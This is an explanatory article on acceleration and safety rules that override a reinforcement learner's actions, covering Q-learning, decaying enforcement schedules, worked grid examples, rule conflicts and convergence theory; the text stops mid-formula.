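# Acceleration rules and safety rules in reinforcement learning

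## How a reinforcement learner explores, and the two kinds of rule

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program normally starts with no knowledge of its task, but its developers usually have some, much of it easy to put into words, such as "slow down before a curve" or "keep away from the cliff". In *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) proposed supplying this knowledge as written rules that can overrule the program's choices during training. They distinguished acceleration rules, which save learning time and have less influence as training goes on, from safety rules, which prevent harm and always stay on. Much other work deals with the same distinction under other names, including heuristics, action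 masks, shields and safety filters.

### States, actions and Q-values

At each step, the learning program, or agent, observes the state of its environment (such as the position on a board or the picture on a screen), takes one of the available actions, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. The agent's policy is the mapping from states to actions that it currently follows. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game.

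The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away and 0.84 to one 17 steps away. Discounting therefore favours the shorter route. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

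A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. An agent with the correct Q-values for the best policy would have nothing left to learn, since it could take the action with the highest value in every state. Q-learning is a method for approaching those values. After each step it moves the old estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the best value available in the next state s′:

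Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the size of the correction, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′.

A new agent's estimates are arbitrary, so it has to explore. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it might never try a better one. The most common scheme is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. The scheme is crude because every action in every state keeps a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions, however badly that action has turned out before. Successive random moves also tend to undo one another, a fault *Reinforcement Learning* calls "dithering". Designers usually lower ε as training proceeds.

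In a small grid the agent can keep its Q-values in a table. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues replaced it with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The network takes the last four frames of the game as input and outputs one Q-value for each valid action. Over the first million of 10 million training frames, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 and then stayed there, so the agent chose every action at random at the start and about a tenth of its actions at random after the first million frames. DQN beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. Researchers have since built versions of DQN meant to learn from less experience, and one benchmark from 2019 scores agents after only 100,000 steps.

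### On-policy and off-policy learning

On-policy methods learn only from actions that the current policy chose. Off-policy methods can learn from actions chosen in any way, including those recorded in old data or chosen by a person. Q-learning is off-policy, so DQN can store past steps in a memory and train on random samples from it, most of which come from earlier versions of the network.

A standard exercise shows how the difference affects behaviour. A grid has a cliff along one edge, and an agent that falls off loses 100 points. Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm similar to Q-learning, learns a detour well away from the edge because its Q-values reflect the falls caused by its own random moves. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the cliff, so the agent still falls off occasionally as long as ε stays above zero.

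The difference matters for rules because an override replaces the agent's chosen action before the agent carries it out, so the agent takes an action that its policy did not choose. Q-learning can treat the result like any other data, but an on-policy method has to account for the change. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) compared two versions of a learner that could pick only valid moves in a real-time strategy game. One version took the restriction into account when it updated its policy, and the other updated as if there were no restriction. Earlier work had found little difference between them on simple tasks, but the first was clearly better on the full game. Off-policy methods have problems too. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that their training can become unstable when they use a neural network and build their targets from their own estimates, and DQN is an off-policy method that does both.

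### Two costs of starting without knowledge

The first problem with random exploration is that it wastes trials. In many tasks almost every action brings a reward of zero, and the agent gets useful feedback only when it reaches the goal by chance. If the goal takes ten particular moves in a row, with four actions available at each step, random play reaches it about once in a million attempts. That may be tolerable in a fast simulator, but it often is not on a machine that runs in real time.

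Random exploration can also lead to harmful trials. *Don't do it* (2022) points out that an agent exploring at random takes no account of safety, and AI safety researchers call the resulting problem safe exploration. Zhang and colleagues consider a robot that must learn in somebody's kitchen because nobody can simulate the kitchen well enough. They also complain of the "cold start", the long early period in which a DQN performs very badly. In a simulator, a cold start only wastes time, but a robot in a kitchen can break things, and it may continue to do so after it has learned its task.

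### What a rule consists of

In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a rule consists of a condition on the state and a set of one or more recommended actions, any of which is acceptable. The rule has no effect when the condition is false. Their first example comes from Flappy Bird, a game in which the player keeps a bird in the air by making it flap. The rule is to flap if the bird is lower than some threshold.

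A rule about the bird's height requires the designer to supply separate code that finds the bird, whereas DQN learned from the screen alone, with no game-specific information.

The agent first picks an action in the usual way, at random or by Q-value. If the action is among those recommended, it goes ahead. If it is not, the program rejects it with a certain probability and carries out a random member of the recommended set instead. (The full algorithm also handles several rules at once.) That probability is the enforcement probability:

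P = p₀·λᵗ

Here p₀ is the starting probability, t counts time, and λ is the decay rate, the factor by which P is multiplied at each count. The original paper writes the decay rate as γ, which is easily confused with the discount factor. An acceleration rule has λ strictly between 0 and 1. A safety rule has p₀ = λ = 1, so P is always 1. *Embedding High-Level Knowledge into DQNs to Learn Faster and More Safely* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2020), a two-page version for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, gives the same definitions.

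Small changes in λ strongly affect how fast the enforcement probability P decays. With p₀ = 1 and λ = 0.99, P halves about every 69 counts and drops below 0.01 before the 500th. With λ = 0.999, each halving takes about 693 counts. The reason for letting P fall is that an untrained network makes worse decisions than a sensible rule, while a trained one may make better decisions. The decay also limits the damage from a mistaken acceleration rule, which stops interfering after a while, whereas a mistaken safety rule interferes permanently.

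Some rules fit neither definition. A rule with p₀ = 0.5 and λ = 1 applies half the time indefinitely. It applies too rarely to count as a safety rule, and it never hands control to the trained network as an acceleration rule should.

### A grid with a trap

Zhang and colleagues tested their safety rule on a grid where the reward is −1 for each move, −600 for falling into a trap and +100 for reaching the goal. The example here uses the same rewards on a smaller, three-by-three grid made up for illustration. The agent starts at the bottom left, the goal is at the top right, and the trap is in the centre. The agent can move up, down, left or right. If it bumps into the outer wall, it stays where it is and receives −1. Moving into the goal or the trap ends the episode and gives only the +100 or −600, without the −1 for a move. There is no discounting (γ = 1).

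The shortest safe route takes four moves and returns 97. If the agent moves up once, it reaches the middle cell of the left column, with the trap immediately to its right. The correct Q-values there are 98 for up, 97 for left (which wastes a move by bumping into the edge), 96 for down and −600 for right.

An agent that explores entirely at random steps into the trap on one visit in four. If it has learned all four values perfectly but keeps ε at 0.1, the final value Mnih and colleagues used, it still takes a random action one time in ten. A quarter of those actions move it right, into the trap, so it falls in on one visit in 40. Learning reduces the number of harmful trials but cannot bring it to zero while this kind of exploration continues.

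The agent is back at the start, under the acceleration rule "move towards the goal". The goal is above and to the right, so the recommended set is {up, right}. The agent chooses left. With p₀ = 1 and λ = 0.99, the enforcement probability at t = 10 is about 0.90. About nine times in ten, the program replaces left with either up or right, chosen at random. About one time in ten, the agent bumps into the wall and loses a point. At t = 500 the program would almost always let the agent go left, but by then the Q-values should have made that choice rare.

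Suppose the agent stands beside the trap under the safety rule "never step into a trap". The rule's condition holds whenever a trap is in a neighbouring cell. Zhang and colleagues write its recommended set as all actions minus those that lead into the trap, which here leaves {up, left, down}. If the agent chooses right, which leads into the trap, the program always overrides the choice, whatever the value of t, and picks one of the other three actions at random. Two of those three waste a move, but the rule should still allow them if it is to be permissive, meaning that it blocks no more than safety requires.

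The acceleration rule can make an agent less safe, so it is not a weaker version of the safety rule. In the cell beside the trap, "move towards the goal" allows up and right, and right leads into the trap. Suppose an agent chooses among the four directions at random, and the rule is at full strength, so it always overrides left and down. The agent picks right a quarter of the time, and the rule allows it. It picks left or down half the time, and half of those overrides send it right. Its chance of entering the trap is therefore one in two, double the chance with no rule. If both rules apply, up is the only action they both allow.

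The safety rule prevents the agent from ever experiencing the loss of 600, so, as a side effect, nothing in the agent's own history lowers the Q-value of stepping right.

### Penalties and demonstrations

The grid already has a penalty, but a penalty leaves the action available and changes the agent's behaviour only after the agent has incurred it, whereas a rule acts beforehand. Penalties may also teach badly. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that negative rewards for invalid moves failed as the number of such moves grew, while blocking the moves outright kept working. In *VAM* (2026), a case study in chess, a move outside the permitted list incurs a fixed penalty and ends the attempt; if the penalty grew without limit, it would amount to a ban. A written rule can be read and edited, but demonstrations record what an expert did and leave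 the reasons implicit. Zhang and colleagues object that learning from demonstrations takes many good examples, and that correcting a piece of human knowledge can mean training again from the beginning.

### Purpose, schedule and form

The names "acceleration" and "safety" describe a rule's purpose, while the formal definitions refer only to its schedule, given by p₀ and λ. The usual examples also differ in form, since "move towards the goal" is a recommendation and "never step into a trap" is a prohibition. Purpose, schedule and form often go together as they do in these examples, but a rule can combine them differently.

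| Rule | Purpose | Schedule | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move towards the goal | Save learning time | Fades | Recommends |
| Never step into the trap | Prevent harm | Permanent | Forbids |
| Make no move that the game does not allow | Save learning time | Permanent | Forbids |
| Brake if an obstacle is within stopping distance | Prevent harm | Permanent | Recommends |

The third row is the clearest case of a mismatch. Many games allow only a few of the conceivable moves in any position, so programmers commonly give the agent an action mask, a list that removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The program sets the network's score for each invalid move to a huge negative number (−100,000,000 in *Gym-μRTS*), which makes the probability of choosing it practically zero. The mask is there to save trials, since an illegal move in a strategy game harms nobody, and *Gym-μRTS* calls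 it the most important addition in its experiments. Yet the formula would class it as a safety rule because it is never removed. DQN had a simple restriction like this built in, since its network had outputs only for the actions valid in each game, which numbered between 4 and 18.

*VAM* lets the trainer change the mask (the list of permitted moves) from one attempt to the next to steer which moves the agent tries.

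Purpose is the hardest of the three to identify from the rule itself, because it depends on where the agent trains. In the grid, the trap is a few coloured pixels and a fall only means spending time on another episode, so "never step into a trap" mostly saves learning time. The same rule becomes a safety rule when the agent is a robot and the trap is a stairwell. The original paper includes a borderline case. Its Flappy Bird rules are meant to stop the bird from flying too high or too low between the pipes. Although they help the bird avoid crashing, the paper classes them as acceleration rules and lets them fade. That seems right for a game, but the same rules would need a different schedule for a drone.

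Whether a rule recommends or forbids matters less than it first seems, because any prohibition can be written as a recommendation of everything else. In Flappy Bird, where the only choices are to flap or do nothing, recommending one action is the same as forbidding the other. When there are more actions, the two kinds of rule differ in how much the rule's author has to know. To forbid the step into the trap, the author only needs to know that this move is bad. Recommending only "up" assumes that the other three moves are all worse, and if that is wrong, the rule steers the agent away from a better move whenever it applies.

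## The rule-interposing algorithm and its original tests

Zhang and colleagues named their method Rule-interposing Learning (RIL). The printed algorithm leaves some details unspecified, which affects how much the experiments can prove.

### One step of the algorithm

At each time step, the program does the following:

1. It picks a provisional action in the usual epsilon-greedy way.
2. It checks the condition of every rule, collects the recommended sets of the rules that apply, and takes their intersection (the actions that all of these rules recommend).
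3. If no rule applies, or the provisional action is in the intersection, the action stands. Otherwise, with probability P, the program replaces it with a random action from the intersection.
4. The agent carries out the resulting action, and the program stores the state, action, reward and next state in memory.
5. The program trains the network on a random sample of stored steps. As usual in DQN, a second copy of the network, which the program updates only occasionally, supplies the values for the training targets.

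Early in training, the provisional action is nearly always random, so a rule's effect is easy to calculate. If the rule recommends k of n available actions, the agent complies with probability k/n + (1 − k/n)·P. In Flappy Bird, where each rule recommends one of the two actions, the agent complies 90% of the time when P is 0.8 and 55% when P is 0.107, compared with 50% without the rule.

The program ignores the Q-values when it picks a replacement. This does little harm at the start, when the Q-values are meaningless. But under a permanent safety rule, the program keeps picking replacements at random even after the network has learned which permitted action is best.

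### What the network learns from an override

The replacement overwrites the provisional action, so the memory holds only the actions the agent took, which suits an off-policy method such as DQN. The network therefore learns the value of an action it would not have chosen, but it learns nothing about the rejected action and may select it again on every later visit to the state.

With a safety rule, the gap can also affect other states, because the training target uses the highest Q-value in the next state even if that value belongs to an action the rule forbids. In the three-by-three example grid, the best move beside the trap is worth 98, so moving up from the start is worth 97. Suppose the untrained network assigns 150 to the forbidden step into the trap. No stored step will ever correct that estimate directly, and the target for moving up from the start becomes −1 + 150 = 149. The agent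 stays out of the trap but overvalues the cell beside it. Taking the maximum over only the permitted actions would remove the error.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) documents a more extreme case. Its agent derived rules from its own play, and a mask then forced it to obey them by removing every other action in the states they covered. Every 50 episodes, the program derived the rules again from the agent's recent play, which contained only actions the mask had permitted, and it never reset its counts of past evidence. Across eight random seeds and six rounds of deriving rules, it never withdrew a rule or changed the action a rule required.

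That agent also learned nothing from the steps on which a rule dictated its action. It used REINFORCE, whose training objective multiplies the return by the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. The mask raised that probability to 1, which made the logarithm zero. In RIL, the network still learns from overridden steps and people write the rules, so the rules cannot become self-confirming in the same way. A fading rule also allows the agent to collect contrary evidence as P falls, but a permanent rule prevents this, so somebody has to find its mistakes by other means.

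### How fast the printed schedule fades

For their acceleration rules, Zhang and colleagues set p₀ = 1 and λ = 0.8, which gives P = 0.8ᵗ. This decay is very fast. P halves about every three counts, reaches 0.107 at t = 10 and is down to 0.012 at t = 20. An override can happen only if a rule applies and the agent's choice breaks it, so the chance of one at count t is at most P. Adding up these maximum chances from t = 1 gives

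0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4

The expected number of overrides is therefore at most 4, however long the count continues.

Whether four overrides matter depends on what t counts, which the paper leaves unclear. In the pseudocode, t numbers the steps within an episode and restarts at 1 in the next. The text calls t a "timestamp", which fits that reading. But the paper justifies the decay on the grounds that the network improves with "more rounds of training" and should then select more of the actions, which makes sense only if t keeps growing throughout training. Gao and colleagues repeat the formula without pseudocode or a value for λ, so the published version does not settle the question.

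The table shows the difference for an invented training run of 1,000 episodes with 200 steps each.

| What t counts | P in the last episode | Maximum expected overrides in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps within an episode | 0.8 at the first step, then falling | 4,000 |
| Steps over all training | Practically zero | 4 |
| Episodes | Practically zero throughout | 800 |

If t counts steps within an episode, the rule never fades over training. A mistaken rule would disrupt the start of every episode, and a good rule would rarely act if its condition arose late in the episode. The Flappy Bird rules apply only while the bird is passing between two pipes. If the bird reached the first pipes at step 40, P would be about 0.0001, and there would be on average at most one override in roughly 1,500 episodes, which is probably too few to speed up learning.

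Counting steps over all training is no more plausible, because the rules would then change about four of 200,000 actions. For P to halve every 20,000 steps, λ would have to be about 0.999965.

Counting episodes fits the stated purpose best. P would stay the same within an episode and be below 1% from the 21st episode onwards, so the rules would give the agent a short but intensive introduction to the game. Even so, they would change at most 0.4% of its actions. Anyone trying to reproduce the results would have to guess which version the authors ran.

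Fernández and Veloso (2006) deliberately restarted the decay in every episode in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. A simulated robot in a grid of rooms had to find a new goal with the help of a policy for an old one. It followed the old policy with probability 1 at the first step of each episode, and they multiplied this probability by 0.95 at every further step. The robot therefore followed the old policy for up to about 20 steps per episode, then mostly relied on what it had learned about the new goal.

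Reusing an old policy worked well when its goal was in the same room as the new one. The average reward passed 0.15 within 100 episodes and settled at around 0.2 after 400. With policies for very different goals, it stayed below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch. These averages include the steps that the old policy chose, so they partly measure that policy rather than the learner. Still, an old policy that guides the learner again in every episode can keep doing harm throughout training, unlike one whose influence fades over the whole run.

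A schedule can avoid the ambiguity by referring to the length of training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to decide which actions suited the agent's current goal, and masked the others. Their coefficient ξ is the chance that a masked action becomes available anyway, so 1 − ξ corresponds to the enforcement probability. For a run of length T, the first 40% follows the formula

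ξ = ½·[1 + cos(π·t / 0.4T)]

which takes ξ from 1 down to 0. It then climbs back to 1 by 0.8T and stays there. The mask therefore has no effect at the very start, applies fully two fifths of the way through and has no effect in the last fifth. A longer run stretches the schedule without changing its shape.

### When rules disagree

If the rules that apply at a given moment have no recommended action in common, RIL ignores them all and uses the action the agent chose. This is reasonable for acceleration rules, since ignoring them only slows the agent down, but it is dangerous for safety rules because the agent can lose all protection when it faces several hazards at once.

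Suppose a robot can drive forward, reverse or stop. A person is standing in front of it, so one rule recommends {reverse, stop}. There is a staircase behind it, so another recommends {forward, stop}. It is also blocking a fire exit, so a third recommends {forward, reverse}. No action satisfies all three rules, so RIL would ignore them all, and the robot could drive into the person. A sensible designer would have it stop, even though it would still be blocking the exit.

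Under RIL's formal definition, a rule set is consistent if every two applicable rules share at least one action, so a designer who checked the robot's rules in pairs beforehand would have missed this conflict. The rules have the same structure as the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, where each pair shares an action but no action is in all three. The correct test is whether all the applicable rules share an action. The algorithm separately checks for this, so it does not try to pick an action from an empty set, but it then leaves the agent unprotected.

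A single rule can fail in a similar way. If the agent in the grid had traps on all four sides and could only move, the safety rule's recommended set would be empty. RIL also uses the empty set to mean that a rule does not apply, so the program would ignore a rule that forbids every action. No move would be safe in that cell anyway, and a rule that checks only one step ahead cannot keep the agent from entering it. On a real machine, however, the designer could often provide a fallback such as an emergency stop.

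Another solution is to rank the rules. *Deduction with Induction* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper co-written by Haodi Zhang and Fangzhen Lin, who both worked on RIL, describes an agent that derives rules from its own play and uses them to choose its next subgoal, such as fetching a key. The agent always applies the first rule in the list whose conditions hold, without an enforcement probability. A conflict can no longer disable the whole set, but the outcome depends on the order of the list, so a designer of safety rules would have to put the rule for the worst hazard first.

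### Combining the two kinds of rule

Zhang and colleagues also print an algorithm for using acceleration rules and safety rules together. It keeps them in separate sets and treats the agent's choice as follows:

- If no safety rule applies, the choice stands.
- If a safety rule applies and the choice is outside the intersection of all the rules, the program looks for actions that both sets recommend.
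- If there are such actions, the program switches to one of them at random with probability P.
- If there are none, it switches to a random action that the safety rules allow.

In this version, the program checks the acceleration rules only when a safety rule applies. In the grid, "move towards the goal" would have an effect only in cells next to a trap.

A more serious fault is that the program may let an unsafe action through. Suppose the agent is beside the trap and chooses right, into it. Up is the only action that both rules allow there. With λ = 0.8 and t = 10, the program switches to up with probability 0.107. The pseudocode gives no instruction for the remaining 89% of cases. If the agent's original choice then stands, the agent steps into the trap, and at t = 20 the chance of this is almost 99%. The program would thus enforce the safety rule less often over time, as it does the acceleration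 rule. The authors presumably meant the program to pick some other safe action, since they define safety rules as always on, but the pseudocode omits that step.

The opposite problem arises when the two sets share no action. Suppose the agent is directly below a trap and the goal is directly above the trap. The acceleration rule recommends only up, which the safety rule forbids, so the intersection of all the rules is empty and every choice lies outside it. Even if the agent chooses the best way round the trap, the program replaces that choice with a random safe move. This continues however much the agent has learned, because this branch does not use P.

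Applying the safety rules first avoids all of these problems:

1. Remove every action that a safety rule forbids. If nothing is left, carry out a fallback action, such as stopping.
2. Choose among the allowed actions, at random with probability ε and otherwise by highest Q-value.
3. Find the allowed actions that all applicable acceleration rules recommend. If there are any and the choice is not among them, switch to one of them at random with probability P.
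4. Carry out the action and store it. In the training target, take the maximum over the allowed actions only.

Beside the trap, the agent can no longer choose right, whatever the value of t. If it chooses left at t = 10, the program changes the move to up with probability 0.107. Below the trap, the acceleration rule recommends none of the safe moves, so the agent chooses among them using the Q-values.

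None of this affects the reported results, because Zhang and colleagues tested the two kinds of rule separately. Gao and colleagues left the combined algorithm out of the conference version.

### The acceleration tests

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues compared DQN with and without acceleration rules on three games. Both versions used the same settings and network, which had three convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 256 units.

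| Game | Rule | Time saved for the same reward | Extra reward in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | Between two pipes, fly neither too high nor too low | 20.00% | 7.67% |
| Space War | Move towards the nearest enemy plane | 7.93% | 81.82% |
| Breakout | Move the paddle towards the ball | 31.97% | 107.55% |

In Space War, the agent's plane moves left and right along the bottom of the screen and fires continuously while enemy planes dive towards it. The rule of lining up with the nearest enemy helps the agent shoot it down, but also puts the agent in the enemy's path, and a collision ends the episode. The rule can make the agent less safe, as "move towards the goal" can when the agent is beside a trap.

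The printed rules contain at least one mistake. Both Space War rules recommend moving left, including the one for an enemy on the right. The Flappy Bird rules recommend flapping near one pipe and doing nothing near the other, and they seem to be reversed if the symbols stand for the upper and lower pipe in that order. Gao and colleagues repeat both pairs unchanged. These are probably misprints, since the rules as printed would have steered the agent badly.

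The rewards come from training episodes, in which the rules could determine some of the actions. Part of any gain may therefore come from the rules' actions rather than from faster learning by the network. This matters most in Breakout and Space War, where the rules apply almost all the time and form a complete strategy. An agent that only followed the ball would play Breakout quite well. The paper does not report how the rules perform on their own, so readers cannot tell how much the network added.

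The paper also does not state which reward level or time limit the percentages are based on, and the two figures for Space War are hard to reconcile. The agent with rules needed about 8% less time to reach the chosen reward level, yet it had 82% more reward after the same time. If both figures describe the end of the same runs, its reward must have risen by 82% in the last 8% of the time. It is more likely that the two measurements were taken at different points.

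"Time" could also mean training steps or clock time. A rule can affect the two differently, since checking it takes computation but may also save some. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crowdsourced Urban Delivery*, Ahamed, Zou and colleagues (2020) added rules to a DQN that assigns parcels to couriers, a method they also call rule-interposing. The rules stop the program from changing the same route again too soon, or from putting two stops back together shortly after separating them. The researchers report that this saves computation and speeds up learning. They also kept the rules on after training, although the rules were meant to save time.

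Zhang and colleagues also tested the same rules on Space War with a different screen size. The agent with rules again learned faster, though they give no percentages. They present this as evidence that people can carry rules over to similar tasks, which is plausible for a rule about left and right. They also observe that some rules became "obsolete" once the network had learned to behave the same way, but they report no measurement of this.

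### The safety test

The only safety test uses the grid world, with the single rule against moving into a trap. The agent with the rule never fell into a trap during training, and from the start it earned much higher rewards than ordinary DQN. The program had the trap locations and blocked every move into them, so the absence of falls shows that the code worked, but not how a safety rule would perform if the program had to recognise hazards from a camera image.

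The higher rewards are weak evidence of better learning, because blocking the trap raises any agent's score. In the three-by-three example grid, an agent that moves at random falls into the trap in six episodes out of seven and averages a return of about −508. With the safety rule, the same random agent always reaches the goal eventually and averages 73. The rule adds about 580 points although the agent has learned nothing. This would still be a benefit for a kitchen robot, since the aim is to prevent damage. Showing whether the rule also helps the agent learn would have required a different measure, such as how soon it found the shortest safe route.

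### Repeated runs and missing comparisons

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues mention repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. Two DQN runs with identical settings can differ because the initial weights and the exploration are random, so gains of 7.67% or 7.93% could easily be due to chance. The doubled reward in Breakout is harder to attribute to chance, although one lucky run could exaggerate it. Fernández and Veloso had averaged ten runs and shown the spread in 2006, and Qi and colleagues averaged five.

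The original tests used acceleration rules in three games and a safety rule in a fourth. They leave a larger gap because they never used both kinds of rule in the same game, or ran the same rule under both the fading and permanent schedules. The Breakout result shows at most that the ball-following rule helped. It cannot show that fading the rule was better than keeping it on permanently, because the tests did not include that comparison. Later experiments have compared the two schedules for the same rules.

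## What theory says about rules that fade

Researchers can settle part of the comparison between fading and permanent rules mathematically, though mostly for agents that keep their Q-values in a table. They can work out which rules change what such an agent finally learns and how much harm a mistaken rule can do.

### Convergence under a fading rule

With probability 1, tabular Q-learning approaches the correct Q-values for the best policy if four conditions hold:

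- There are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded.
- The discount factor γ is below 1. (The example grid, where γ is 1, needs a slightly different proof.)
- The correction size η shrinks at a suitable rate. Its values must add up to infinity, so that the agent can recover from any starting estimate, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise averages out. Setting η to 1/k on the kth try of an action in a state satisfies both requirements.
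- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

A rule can interfere only with the last condition. Q-learning is off-policy, so a rule changes which actions the agent tries but not the values that the estimates approach. Suppose a rule opposes one of the n actions in some state, and the agent explores with a fixed ε. On each visit, the agent still carries out that action with a probability of at least

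(ε/n)·(1 − P)

With four actions, ε = 0.1, p₀ = 1 and λ = 0.99, the chance of trying the action is 1 in 4,000 at t = 1 and about 1 in 40 at t = 500. Since this chance never falls to zero, the agent tries the action infinitely often in an endless run, and its Q-values end up the same as they would without the rule.

Q-learning converges to the same values as it would without the rule even if P never falls, although a rule that applies half the time indefinitely keeps interfering with what the agent does. On-policy methods such as Sarsa learn the values of the behaviour the agent actually follows, including the overrides, so P has to fall to zero before they can converge to the values they would have learned without the rule.

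Schedules that restart at full strength in every episode, like that of Fernández and Veloso, can violate the last condition. If every episode began in the same state and never returned there, the agent would only ever take the old policy's action in that state. Fernández and Veloso's robot started from random positions, which avoids the problem. The pseudocode of Zhang and colleagues also avoids it, because P is already below 1 at the first step.

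### A permanent rule solves a smaller problem

If P stays at 1, the agent never tries the forbidden actions. As long as the training target takes the maximum over permitted actions only, the Q-values converge to the correct values for a smaller problem in which the forbidden actions do not exist. The best policy for the smaller problem may be as good as the best policy for the original problem or much worse, but it cannot be better, because every policy that obeys the rule was already available in the original problem.

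In the three-by-three grid, a permanent ban on moving up from the start does not reduce the agent's best possible return, because the route along the bottom edge also returns 97. A more cautious permanent rule, "never enter a cell next to a trap", would prevent the agent from ever reaching the goal, however long it trained. Both cells it can reach from the start are next to the trap, so it could only bump into the outer wall, losing a point each time. If the same rule faded, the agent would eventually find a route worth 97. Permanent safety rules risk the same kind of loss, and the next section covers a theorem on when a safety filter avoids it.

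### What a wrong rule costs

Suppose a wrong rule loses D points of reward per episode when it is always enforced. Over N episodes, a permanent rule loses N·D, which grows without limit. Now suppose P starts at 1 and is multiplied by λ after each episode, and the loss shrinks in proportion. The total direct loss is then at most

D·(1 + λ + λ² + …) = D/(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.99 this comes to 100D, however long training lasts.

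| Decay rate per episode | Loss after 1,000 episodes | Loss after 10,000 episodes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5D | 5D | 5D |
| 0.99 | 100D | 100D | 100D |
| 0.999 | 632D | 1,000D | 1,000D |
| 1 (permanent) | 1,000D | 10,000D | None |

A loss proportional to P is realistic if the rule has one opportunity to interfere in each episode. If it has 20 opportunities, and a single override loses all D points, the chance of losing them is 1 − (1 − P)²⁰, which is far greater than P when P is small. With λ = 0.99, the total loss is then about 360D, which is worse than 100D but still finite.

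The formula covers only the damage from the overrides themselves. A wrong rule also leaves the agent with little experience of the better actions, so the agent may keep behaving badly after the rule has faded. This can last a long time if the better route needs several moves in a row that the rule opposes. If the agent chooses ten such moves, the probability that the rule overrides none of them is (1 − P)¹⁰, which is about one in 1,000 when P is 0.5 and about one in three when P is 0.1. P takes about 230 episodes to fall to 0.1 with λ = 0.99, and about 2,300 with λ = 0.999.

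The formula also does not limit the damage in a single episode, so if a wrong rule can wreck a robot, D includes the robot's price.

Fading also has a drawback when the rule is right. *Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer* (2013) criticised policy reuse because the algorithm switches to Q-learning after an initial phase, even if one of the old policies is already the best policy for the new task. When an acceleration rule fades, the loss is usually limited, because the agent catches up as it learns. After a safety rule fades, however, falls into the trap would accumulate without limit if ε is fixed, because random moves would still take even a fully trained agent there now and then.

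### Time-saving rules that can stay on

A rule that saves time can be permanent if it never removes an action that is better than everything it leaves. More precisely, for every action a that it removes in a state s, some remaining action b must satisfy

Q*(s, b) ≥ Q*(s, a)

where Q* stands for the correct Q-values under the best policy. Each state then keeps at least one of its best actions, so the best policy for the smaller problem is also a best policy for the original one.

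Invalid moves usually meet this condition because attempting one only wastes a turn, so a mask against them doesn't need to fade. Duplicate actions also meet it. If two buttons have the same effect, the designer can remove either one but not both, because a removed action must be compared with one that remains.

Whole action sequences can also be duplicates. In an open grid, going up and then right leads to the same cell as going right and then up. *More Efficient Exploration with Symbolic Priors on Action Sequence Equivalences* (2021) used knowledge of such duplicates to calculate exploration probabilities that take the agent to more new states, and replaced DQN's epsilon-greedy scheme with them.

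Some actions are dominated, meaning that another action is always at least as good. In *Bayesian Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Prior Knowledge Rules*, Titsias and Nikoloutsopoulos (2018) multiplied the usual probability of each action by a factor representing prior knowledge, where a factor of zero removes the action. As their agent learned to solve mazes, it recorded moves that left it in place and pairs of moves that undid each other, such as left and then right, and avoided repeating them. They argue that ignoring uninteresting parts of the state space may be the only way to learn efficiently in very large problems, provided those parts contain no information about the best policy.

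Both of their rules have exceptions. A move that changes nothing is worth making if staying put brings a reward, or if every alternative brings a loss. Moving left and then right does not restore a game's original state if enemies move in the meantime. Chance can also mislead the agent. If a robot's wheels slip once, a rule based on that failure would permanently remove a move that normally works.

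Most rules of thumb do not qualify for permanent use. Flapping when the bird is low may nearly always be right, but to make that rule permanent, the designer would have to prove that doing nothing is never better.

### Guidance through the choice of action

Fernández and Veloso (2012), in *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning*, proved a lower bound on the average reward an agent earns while it is still learning. An old policy counts as similar to the new task, to degree δ, if learning with its help earns on average more than a fraction δ of the best possible reward. If the agent's library of old policies always contains such a policy, and the agent estimates average rewards with accuracy c, its average reward during learning is more than c·δ times the best possible. For δ = 0.5 and c = 0.95, the bound is 47.5% of the best possible reward.

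This guarantee adds little to its premise, because the definition of similarity already includes the reward gained from reuse. It assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the new task. The proof also seems to leave out the episodes spent on less useful policies from the library, which lower the average reward.

The agent's method of selecting policies is more useful than the theorem. The agent keeps a running average of the reward from each old policy and from the new one, and increasingly picks the policy with the highest average. In the grid of rooms, when none of the old policies suited the task, the agent stopped using them and learned about as fast as a purely greedy agent without a library. By contrast, a fixed schedule such as P = p₀·λᵗ removes good and bad rules at the same speed. *An Optimal Online Method of Selecting Source Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also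 lowers the chance of reusing any old policy over the whole run, so the agent ends up as an ordinary epsilon-greedy learner.

Heuristics can influence the choice of action without dictating it. Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa (2012), in *Heuristically Accelerated Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus H to the Q-values, so that the agent normally takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξ·H(s, a)

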